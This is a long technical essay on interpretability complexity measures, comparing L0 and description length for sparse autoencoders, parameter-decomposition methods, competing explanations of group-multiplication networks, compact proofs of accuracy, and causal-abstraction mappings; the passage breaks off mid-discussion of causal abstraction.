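Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. Each then takes H(0.1) = 0.469 bits to encode. If they are independent, "both" has probability 0.01, and "A only" and "B only" each have probability 0.09.

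| A and B occur together on | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When A and B are independent, L0 selects the split dictionary and description length selects the unsplit one. When they usually occur together, both measures select the split dictionary. With these probabilities, the description-length ranking changes once A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs. This seems sensible, since a frequent combination may be worth its own dictionary entry.

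However, the result depends on coding each feature separately. Both dictionaries describe the same four situations (neither, A only, B only, both). A code that assigns one codeword to each situation needs at least 0.938 bits on average in the independent case and 0.680 in the other, whichever dictionary we use, so it doesn't favor either. Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately because people need to understand them one at a time. They call this requirement independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, and nobody can study how all of them interact. So a requirement about readers, expressed as a restriction on the code, rules out the split dictionary.

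Ayonrinde and colleagues relax this restriction for features that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "bird". Suppose half of all inputs involve an animal and half of those involve a bird. An ordinary SAE might learn "bird" and "other animal", with an L0 of 0.5 and a description length of 2 × H(0.25) = 1.62 bits. A hierarchical code first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, but L0 rises to 0.75 because a bird now activates two features. Description length always favours such a hierarchy, while L0 never does. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people can still understand each hierarchy as a unit.

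Description length doesn't always select the basic features, either. Suppose every input in the example of colours and shapes shows one coloured shape, and all nine combinations are equally common. The six basic features take 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits, and the nine combinations take 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53. So even with separate coding, description length, like L0, selects combinations such as "blue square", although colour and shape are independent. Unlike in the case of A and B, every input needs both a colour and a shape, so a single name for the pair saves bits every time.

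### Width, precision and tolerance

The ranking of two SAEs can also depend on how precisely we record the activations. In an example with invented numbers, two SAEs have equal errors. The narrow one has L0 = 65 and D = 25,000, and the wide one has L0 = 50 and D = 1,000,000.

| Precision B | Narrow SAE, bits per token | Wide SAE, bits per token | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,405 | 1,347 | Wide |
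| 2 | 1,080 | 1,097 | Narrow |

The two SAEs have equal description lengths near B = 3.1. At higher precision, each active feature takes more bits, so the wide SAE has the shorter description because it uses fewer active features. At low precision, most of the bits identify which features are active, and this takes fewer bits with a smaller dictionary. L0 selects the wide SAE regardless of B. If the description also includes the dictionary, then at B = 7 the wide SAE's extra 975,000 entries add more bits than it saves unless the data contain at least about 90 million tokens.

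In Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure, the researcher sets B by rounding the activations more and more coarsely, stopping before the error exceeds a tolerance. B therefore depends on the tolerance, which the researcher still has to choose.

Its influence is clear in the eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small. They published each one's dictionary size, L0 and average squared error. The last column below gives the MDL bound with B = 7.

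| Dictionary size D | L0 | Error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

If we tolerate an error of up to 1.5, the four largest SAEs qualify. L0 selects the one with 49,152 features, and description length selects the one with 12,288. This disagreement doesn't depend on the exact precision, because the smaller dictionary has the shorter code at any B below about 29.

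But from top to bottom the error falls and the number of bits rises, so each of the eight SAEs has the shortest description among those that meet some error tolerance. The researcher must therefore decide how much error to accept before using description length to choose a dictionary size. A proper MDL search would also tune the sparsity of each SAE to reach the same error, whereas Leask and colleagues trained all eight with the same penalty. Tuning might change which size gives the shortest description at a given tolerance, but the researcher would still have to choose the tolerance.

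### Are the shortest features the true ones?

Some researchers have hoped that a sufficiently large SAE would find the features a model really uses. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). The set that gives the shortest description might seem a natural candidate, since it should neither include redundant features nor omit useful ones.

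To test completeness, they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a feature lowers the smaller SAE's error, it carries information the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now represents it twice. To sort features quickly, they compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

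To test whether the features are atomic, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 features. It split the Albert Einstein feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of the original feature.

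Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives canonical features, and recommend trying several sizes on each task. Description length could provide a rule for choosing the size, but the rule would need a tolerance, and in the examples above description length sometimes selects combinations over their parts.

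Even when the size of an SAE is fixed, training does not produce a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

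SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. These features were on average harder to interpret than the shared ones, but some had clear meanings that a researcher with only one of the other SAEs would have missed. SAEs with more features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

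The MDL bound, L0 × (B + log₂ D), is the same for two such SAEs because both are TopK SAEs with the same dictionary size and the same number of active features. An exact code based on how often each feature is active might give description lengths that differ by a few bits. But there would be little reason to think the SAE with the slightly shorter description had the true features, since another run might produce an even shorter one.

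Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to local optima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Their results therefore leave open whether a single best dictionary exists, but show that ordinary training doesn't reliably find one. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of this type had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

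### Splitting the weights

Features describe the results of a computation, but a researcher may prefer to divide up the weights that carry it out. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one vector and writes it as a sum of C vectors of the same length, called parameter components. A component can include weights from several layers, and one weight can be divided among several components.

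APD looks for components that add up to the original weights. On any one input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output, and each component should be simple, as measured by its rank. A rank-one matrix reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. When a component involves several weight matrices, APD adds up its ranks across them.

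Braun and colleagues derive their objective from description length. For each input, the ideal version of their loss is

the sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank).

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the component. The second originally represented the α bits needed to record how much a rank-one piece contributes to the output. If every component has rank one, the formula becomes L0 × (α + log₂ C), which is the SAE bound with α in place of B and C in place of D.

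The rank term discourages merging components. With α = 0, only the number of active components matters, so merging two components that are ever active together always shortens the description. Eventually a single component contains the entire network. It is active on every input, but identifying it takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. As α grows, two components must be active together more consistently for merging to shorten the description, and in the limit all components have rank one. Braun and colleagues therefore describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition.

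Suppose that two rank-one components are each active on 10% of inputs, that both are active on 8%, and that log₂ C = 10. These numbers are invented. Kept separate, the components cost an average of

2 × 0.10 × (10 + α) = 2 + 0.2α

bits per input. Merged, they form a component of rank two that is active whenever either of them was, which is on 12% of inputs. It costs

0.12 × (10 + 2α) = 1.2 + 0.24α.

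Merging saves bits if α is below 20. If α is larger, it costs too much to include both pieces on the 4% of inputs that need only one of them. The threshold changes rapidly with the overlap:

| Both active on | Merge if α is below |
|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.56 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 8% | 20 |
| 9.9% | 495 |

A count of active components always favours merging here, since merging lowers the count from 0.20 to 0.12 per input. But the description-length criterion keeps the components separate for any α above 20. If α retained its original meaning, a researcher could set it according to how precisely the contributions need to be recorded, but it has no natural value when it is used to control resolution.

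### Fixing the rank and merging later

In practice, APD can't minimise its ideal loss because the number of active components and the rank both change in jumps, so Braun and colleagues used smoother substitutes. They used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input, and kept a fixed number of them. In small networks built with known mechanisms, this recovered those mechanisms with a small error. But every component needed as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings.

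*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with SPD, a method that needs less compute. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so rank is fixed rather than penalised. This corresponds to starting from the limit of very large α, where no components merge. A small additional network estimates how causally important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable). Training then weakens the less important subcomponents by random amounts and checks whether the output stays the same. The complexity penalty is essentially the sum of the importances, a smooth version of L0. SPD leaves the researcher to group subcomponents into larger components afterwards.

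Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, makes the ablation test harder by searching for the combinations of ablations that do the most damage. It split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents that the model uses, of which an average of 205 are important at each token.

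VPD also includes an explicit rule for merging. As in APD's ideal loss, each use of a group adds log₂ k + α × rank to the description length, where k is the number of groups. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two terms by imagining two receivers. The first receives descriptions of the model's behaviour on a whole data set. It gets the dictionary of groups once, in advance, and then needs only the names of the active groups. The formula leaves out the length of the dictionary. The second receives a description for a single input and has no dictionary, so the message must contain the matrices themselves and gets longer as their rank grows.

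Here α represents how much we care about one receiver compared with the other. A high α suits someone who wants to understand a single strange answer, because the explanation then contains no machinery that this answer didn't use. For a general account of the model, a low α is better because the same few groups then reappear across many inputs. Both aims are reasonable, and they can lead us to select different parts.

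For two rank-one groups that are active equally often, VPD's approximate threshold for merging is

α < c / (1 − c) × (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the probability that one is active given that the other is. In the example above, c = 0.8 and log₂ k = 10, so the threshold is 4 × 5 = 20, which agrees with the direct calculation. However, the general merging formula in the same appendix contains a symbol that the paper defines as the number of inputs on which both groups are active. Read literally, it charges the merged group for 8% of inputs instead of 12%, and merging saves bits at every α. The threshold follows only if the symbol stands for the inputs on which at least one group is active. This is probably what Bushnaq and colleagues intended, since they define a merged group as important whenever any of its members is.

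They acknowledge that they did not search carefully for a good value of α. They had little need to, because most subcomponents were easy to interpret without merging, and they rarely used the groups. Still, the resolution of the groups they report is more or less arbitrary. The rule also compares importances only at the same token, so it can't detect that two subcomponents belong together if one always acts at an earlier token than the other.

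### What stops the parts from multiplying

A rank-one matrix can contain more than one mechanism. In a theoretical construction that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, a layer contains groups of eight small circuits that share the same starting or target neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the eight sum to a rank-one matrix, so the group has the same rank as a single circuit. Counting active subcomponents doesn't separate the circuits either, because exactly one subcomponent is active at a time whether or not we split the group.

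VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a subcomponent is important. Over 1,000 tokens, a subcomponent that is important 500 times contributes 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,484. Two that are important 250 times each together contribute 500 × log₂ 251, or about 3,986, so splitting lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues argue from description length that the weights of a frequently used subcomponent take more bits to record, because rounding errors in them do damage every time it is used. But they also say they settled on the formula largely through trial and error.

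A reward for splitting could recreate the problem with SAEs. In the extreme case, a decomposition could have one component for every input, each reproducing the network's output on that input alone. Exactly one component would always be active, as in the one-hot code, and the decomposition would be just as uninformative. VPD's measure of fit rules this out because it requires the output to be preserved when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, including when some or all of them stay on. If training splits one mechanism into ten specialised copies, leaving several on at once makes the output too large and points it in the wrong direction.

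The safeguard seems to work. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time. They compared it with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, and found that the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. A stricter test of fit thus prevents splitting in VPD, even though the complexity penalty alone would encourage it.

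How strict the test should be is also open. Damaging ablations found by a 20-step search changed the model's output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but those found by a 320-step search destroyed it (40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues would like the model to be more robust than this, but not completely robust. Unused circuits contribute a little noise, and a thorough search can find ablations that add up this noise until it changes the output. Passing every such test would require including circuits that hardly matter, which would make the description longer.

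Different runs can produce a similar number of parts without producing the same parts. For each subcomponent in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar one in another run that started from different random numbers, and averaged the similarities. The average was 0.28 for whole subcomponents, compared with 0.01 before training, and about 0.5 for the directions that subcomponents read from or write to. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, with averages of 0.81 and 0.61 for two types, but transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached only 0.44 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and think there may be a whole space of equally good ones.

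The way of counting sparsity made little difference to the comparison between VPD and transcoders. VPD offered a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy whether sparsity was measured by active parts per weight matrix, active parts per MLP, or the total number of parameters in the active parts. The training objective did change the result. Transcoders trained on the final output could beat VPD in the conditions they were trained for, increasing the model's loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. When each layer instead received the imperfect output of the transcoders before it, they increased the loss by between 2.9 and 3.5, while VPD increased it by at most 0.42.

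### Which description should be short?

SAEs shorten the description of a network's activations, while APD and its successors shorten the description of the weights that matter on each input. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, an interpreter wants a short description of the computation itself, meaning how the network transforms its input into its output step by step, and neither approach quite provides this. They call the length of the weights' description a proxy for the length of that description, and have no reason to believe that their combination of rank and frequency is the best one.

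In the second attention layer of their model, 15 subcomponents in use help to compute the queries and 48 help to compute the keys, so the description-length formula counts 63 parts. But an attention score depends on how each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent, which gives 15 × 48 = 720 possible interactions. The strength of these interactions also varies between heads and with the distance between tokens. Many of them may be negligible, but the formula would give the same score whether only ten mattered or all 720 did, as long as the subcomponents had the same ranks and were active equally often. The computation would be far more complex to follow if all 720 mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

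## Does the shortest explanation also give the fastest proof?

The complexity measures so far count either the parts of an explanation or the bits needed to write it down. We could instead measure how much work an explanation saves in proving that a network's answers are correct. Someone who understands how the network finds its answers should be able to prove them correct without checking every input, and a better explanation should allow a faster proof. Researchers have tried this measure on a task for which two teams had published rival explanations of the same kind of network.

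### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a row of objects. Swapping the first two objects turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two turns BAC into BCA. The same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. Three objects have six permutations, including the one that changes nothing, and doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the six. A set of operations that combine this way and can all be undone is a group. The operations are the group's elements, and combining two of them is called multiplying them. The group of all permutations of five objects, S₅, has 120 elements, so its multiplication table has 14,400 entries.

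The networks in this dispute learn that table. They take in two permutations, pass them through one layer of neurons, and score each of the 120 possible answers. Each neuron adds a number that depends on one input to a number that depends on the other, and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative.

One team explained these networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. For example, if the corners of an equilateral triangle are labeled A, B and C, each of the six permutations of the labels corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. In this example, the trace is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, 0 for each of the three reflections and −1 for each of the two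 other rotations.

The other team used cosets. The two permutations that leave C in last place form a smaller group, called a subgroup. If we follow each of them with a swap of the last two objects, we get ACB and BCA, the two arrangements with C in the middle. These form a coset of the subgroup. Cosets formed this way group the six permutations by where C ends up. If we do the swap first instead, the cosets group them by which letter ends up last.

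### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Given the inputs a and b, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the product ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply this matrix by the one that undoes c. The trace of the result is the score of c.

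If c is the right answer, undoing it returns everything to its starting position, so the trace is as large as it can be. In the triangle example, the right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. The S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two representations, one with 4×4 matrices and one that only records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps.

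Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm. In their main example, each neuron tests whether a particular object ends up in a particular target place:

1. One input to the neuron depends on where the first permutation sends the object. The other depends on the place from which the second permutation fills the target.
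2. The two numbers cancel if these places match. For instance, places 1 to 5 might contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation and the opposite values for the other.
3. If the sum is positive, the object can't be in the target place, and the output layer favours the answers that put it elsewhere.
4. The 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify every permutation in S₅.

A negative sum also means the places differ, but the neuron then outputs 0, as it does for a match. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects these cases. Other neurons use other subgroups in a similar way.

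The matrix algorithm is easier to state, and the same three steps work for any finite group. But the second step is short only if the description language has "multiply two matrices" as a basic operation. The neurons can only add numbers and cut off negative values, and Chughtai and colleagues did not fully explain how the neurons multiply matrices using only these operations.

### The evidence for each side

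Chughtai and colleagues relied on finding the matrices in the network and removing them. The traces for the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. They could also recover the 4×4 matrix for ab almost perfectly from the neurons' activations. Deleting this matrix from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the parts that their algorithm doesn't use did not raise the loss.

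Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication in their networks, except in the even-or-odd case, where the matrices are single numbers. They showed that the traces also reflect how many cosets two permutations share, so the pattern in the scores fits either algorithm. They considered their interventions decisive. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to every neuron reduced accuracy to 0%, because matching places no longer cancelled, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. When they let the neurons output the size of a negative sum instead of 0, the loss fell further, as expected if the neurons test whether two numbers cancel.

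*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi et al., 2024) repeated these interventions on networks that had learned addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one that contains only zero, so the coset algorithm can't work. The interventions still changed performance in the same directions, so they are weak evidence that the S₅ networks use cosets.

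However, the two cases may be more alike than this control suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, which don't require exact subgroups. On the matrix side, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how features based on representations emerge when a two-layer network trains on the complete multiplication table.

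### An explanation that combines both

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons. In the triangle example, every matrix moves corners onto corners. Suppose a neuron's input is the height at which one corner ends up. This height is a simple function of the matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect. It is also the same for all permutations that send the corner to the same place, so it is constant on cosets. For the 4×4 matrices of S₅, the corresponding shape has five corners in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues call such a set of corners a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) stands for the representation.

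What the earlier explanations lacked was an account of how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found neurons for every ordered pair of corners, b and b′, all of which measure height in the same direction, a. For inputs x and y, these neurons give the answer z a score of

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′),

where the sum covers all pairs of corners and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Relabelling the corners turns this into a formula in which x, y and z appear only as x⁻¹zy⁻¹. We can think of this combination as the error in the answer, because it is the permutation that changes nothing exactly when z is right.

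For the triangle, an answer's score is a constant minus the total distance by which its error moves corners upwards. With invented heights of 1, 0 and −1, this distance is 0 for the right answer and 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 for the five wrong ones. The right answer therefore scores 1 more than the closest wrong answers for every pair of inputs, and checking a single pair is enough to prove this.

The corners also help to explain which representations the networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected a preference for small matrices, but S₅ has two representations with 4×4 matrices, and the networks learned one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs only 5 corners, and so 25 pairs, while the other needs 10 corners and 100 pairs. They report that the number of corners correctly ranks all the representations by how often networks learn them, while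 matrix size does not. Training seems to favour simplicity here, but only if we measure simplicity by something like the number of neurons required.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A researcher uses the explanation to write a program, called a verifier, that computes a percentage from a network's weights, and proves that this percentage can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the verifier on a network then proves a lower bound on its accuracy. Most of the proof is a record of the run, so a fast verifier gives a short, or compact, proof. A good explanation should let the verifier quickly produce a tight bound, meaning one close to the true accuracy.

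Two verifiers work without an explanation of the network. One always returns 0% as its lower bound on accuracy, which is correct but useless. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but takes a long time.

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. There are about 17 million possible inputs.

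| Verifier | Approximate operations | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treats the network's main paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses how attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Compared with brute force, the second verifier lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points and needs about four million times fewer operations. The third lowers it by another 25 points and needs 16 times fewer operations than the second. The bounds fall because the verifiers have to cover the worst possible behaviour of whatever the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues compare to an ablation that always uses the most damaging replacement. Among verifiers that approximated attention by a single pattern, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed this pattern more closely.

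### One hundred networks

The verifiers that Wu and colleagues wrote for the group task also take in an interpretation string, which labels the neurons according to the explanation. The bound has to hold even if the labels are wrong, so nobody can improve it by simply writing in the string that the network is always right. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
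2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit.

They trained 100 networks with 128 neurons each on S₅ and obtained these results:

| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
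| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55% of networks that fit the explanation | 91.7% | not given |

The ρ-set verifier's bounds averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks received a bound near 100% and most of the others received 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that 45 networks departed from their explanation. In some, for example, the neurons didn't all measure height in the same direction. These networks did badly partly by design, because the verifier checks for a common direction. Still, Wu and colleagues discovered that their understanding was incomplete only when the proofs failed, because all 100 networks showed both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

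### No explanation and the slowest proof

Brute force needs no interpretation string, so its explanation is zero bits long. The ρ-set verifier needs a string that describes every neuron. Assigning each of the 128 neurons one of seven representations and one of 25 pairs of corners would alone take about 950 bits. For a network on which both verifiers guarantee nearly 100%, description length therefore selects brute force, while running time selects the ρ-sets. Including the network's weights in the description wouldn't change this, because both verifiers need them.

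Ayonrinde and Jaburi support compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together. This works only if the measure of simplicity includes running time, because if description length were the only measure, a method that explains nothing would score best.

Programs in general can often be made faster by making them longer. Suppose we want to prove that 8,633 isn't prime. A short program can try 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a divisor, which takes 88 attempts. If we add the hint "89 × 97", the program needs only one multiplication. The hint makes the input longer and the proof faster, and a wrong hint can't mislead us because the product wouldn't be 8,633. An interpretation string helps a verifier in the same way. Time-bounded versions of Kolmogorov complexity take account of both length and running time.

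The size of the speed-up depends on how running time is measured. In theory, brute force takes time proportional to m|G|³, where m is the number of neurons and |G| is the size of the group, and the ρ-set verifier takes time proportional to m|G|². For S₅, the ratio is 120, but the measured speed-up was only about threefold. Gross and colleagues note that the length of a proof also depends on the proof system. They accept any system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length.

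The 0.75 seconds also exclude the time spent finding the labels. Wu and colleagues ran their labelling procedure several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Brute force is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know the accuracy of one such network. But it soon becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. For transformers that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The verifier that treats the main paths separately guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, in under two minutes.

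### What a failed proof means

Wu and colleagues do not treat the coset verifier's 0% bound as strong evidence against the coset explanation. Turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and they acknowledge that their verifier may allow for worse cases than necessary. The explanation doesn't mention the constants that the networks add to their output scores, so they also trained networks without these constants, but the bound stayed at 0%.

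The explanation is probably part of the problem. It requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel when the places match, but doesn't specify how far their sum is from zero when the places differ. If the sum could be close to zero for many wrong answers, the network might not be able to distinguish them from the right one. A verifier based on this explanation has to account for that distance separately.

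Still, the bound can depend heavily on the skill of the person who writes the verifier. One of Gross and colleagues' verifiers approximates two parts of the network with simpler matrices and guarantees 61.0% accuracy. Another version bounds the leftover errors more crudely and guarantees only 0.0003%, with about as many operations. Both simplify the same parts of the network, so the low bound is weak evidence that the researchers misunderstood it. A tight bound is much better evidence that they understood it, because a verifier can't reach one with less computation than brute force unless it uses some real regularity in the network.

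A worst-case guarantee can also require more than we normally expect of an explanation. In Gross and colleagues' transformers, attention depends on a product of four matrices, and this product is very close to a single simple pattern. Approximating each matrix separately leaves four small errors. These do little harm in the network, but a proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to allow for the worst combination, which makes the bound worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might replace strict proofs with estimates for the typical case. I would hesitate to say that someone doesn't understand the mechanism if they have identified the pattern and know that the remainder is noise.

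The result also depends on what the verifier must guarantee. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of bounding the networks' loss, which reflects the probability each network assigns to the right answer. Neither gave a useful bound, although the same explanation had guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for many of the networks.

### Proofs for language models

Gross and colleagues leave open whether compact proofs can scale to large models, and argue that the main obstacle is the difficulty of understanding such models in the first place. Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a crosscoder could in principle remove this second obstacle. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. The proof follows the reconstruction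 error through the model:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + error added by the layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 at every layer, an early error could grow 1,024-fold over ten layers. In practice, the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but worthless for a complete model.

Part of the added error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted on average for 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising the other features' contributions during training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction loss by about 20%. This penalty measures another kind of simplicity, since an SAE or crosscoder can have few active features that still interact in many neurons.

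Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify one layer at a time; their verifiers can't yet track variants of a sentence through a whole model. They prove a limit on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the model's activations, over a range of activations that covers variants of a sentence, such as versions with synonyms. When they retrained an SAE for GPT-2 to reduce this limit, sparsity and ease of proof improved together. The limit fell by about 90%, and the number of active features fell by 81% to an average of 13.9. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest for all the variants. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

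*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses similar verifiers to search for circuits. Its algorithms can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs, or that the circuit is minimal. The paper formalises several notions of minimality, so a researcher still has to choose which one to prove.

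## How much complexity can hide in the mapping?

The interpretation strings that Wu and colleagues gave their verifier are mappings, since they state each neuron's role in the algorithm. A complexity measure that counts only the algorithm leaves out the mapping. But a mapping can be complicated enough to perform some of the algorithm's computation, and then algorithms that the network doesn't use will seem to fit the network.

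### Swapping one variable

The swap tests on the XOR networks are based on causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. The mapping determines which change in the network matches each change in the algorithm.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, test an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and raises the tens by one if a carry variable is 1. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but give it the carry from 18 + 11, it answers 81. To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher takes four steps:

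1. Run the network on 18 + 11 and record its activations at one layer.
2. Run it on 27 + 64 up to the same layer.
3. Use the mapping to translate both sets of activations into variables. Copy the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, and translate the result back into activations.
4. Let the network finish from there, and check whether it answers 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

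### What a mapping can compute

In the simplest mappings, each variable is a group of neurons, and the third step just copies their activations. Even under this restriction, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings in one XOR network.

A network may also spread a variable over neurons that carry other variables. Suppose two neurons have the activations u + v and u − v. Copying either neuron changes both u and v, but a mapping that first rotates the axes by 45° can copy u alone. A rotation is a linear mapping, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced a method that learns the rotation by gradient descent.

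Rotations can't find every variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's size to store the symbol's position. A non-linear mapping could separate the two, but it could also compute things that the network doesn't.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise. The natural algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether they are equal. A different circuit computes D₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and D₂, which is the final answer computed directly from all four objects. Its output copies D₂.

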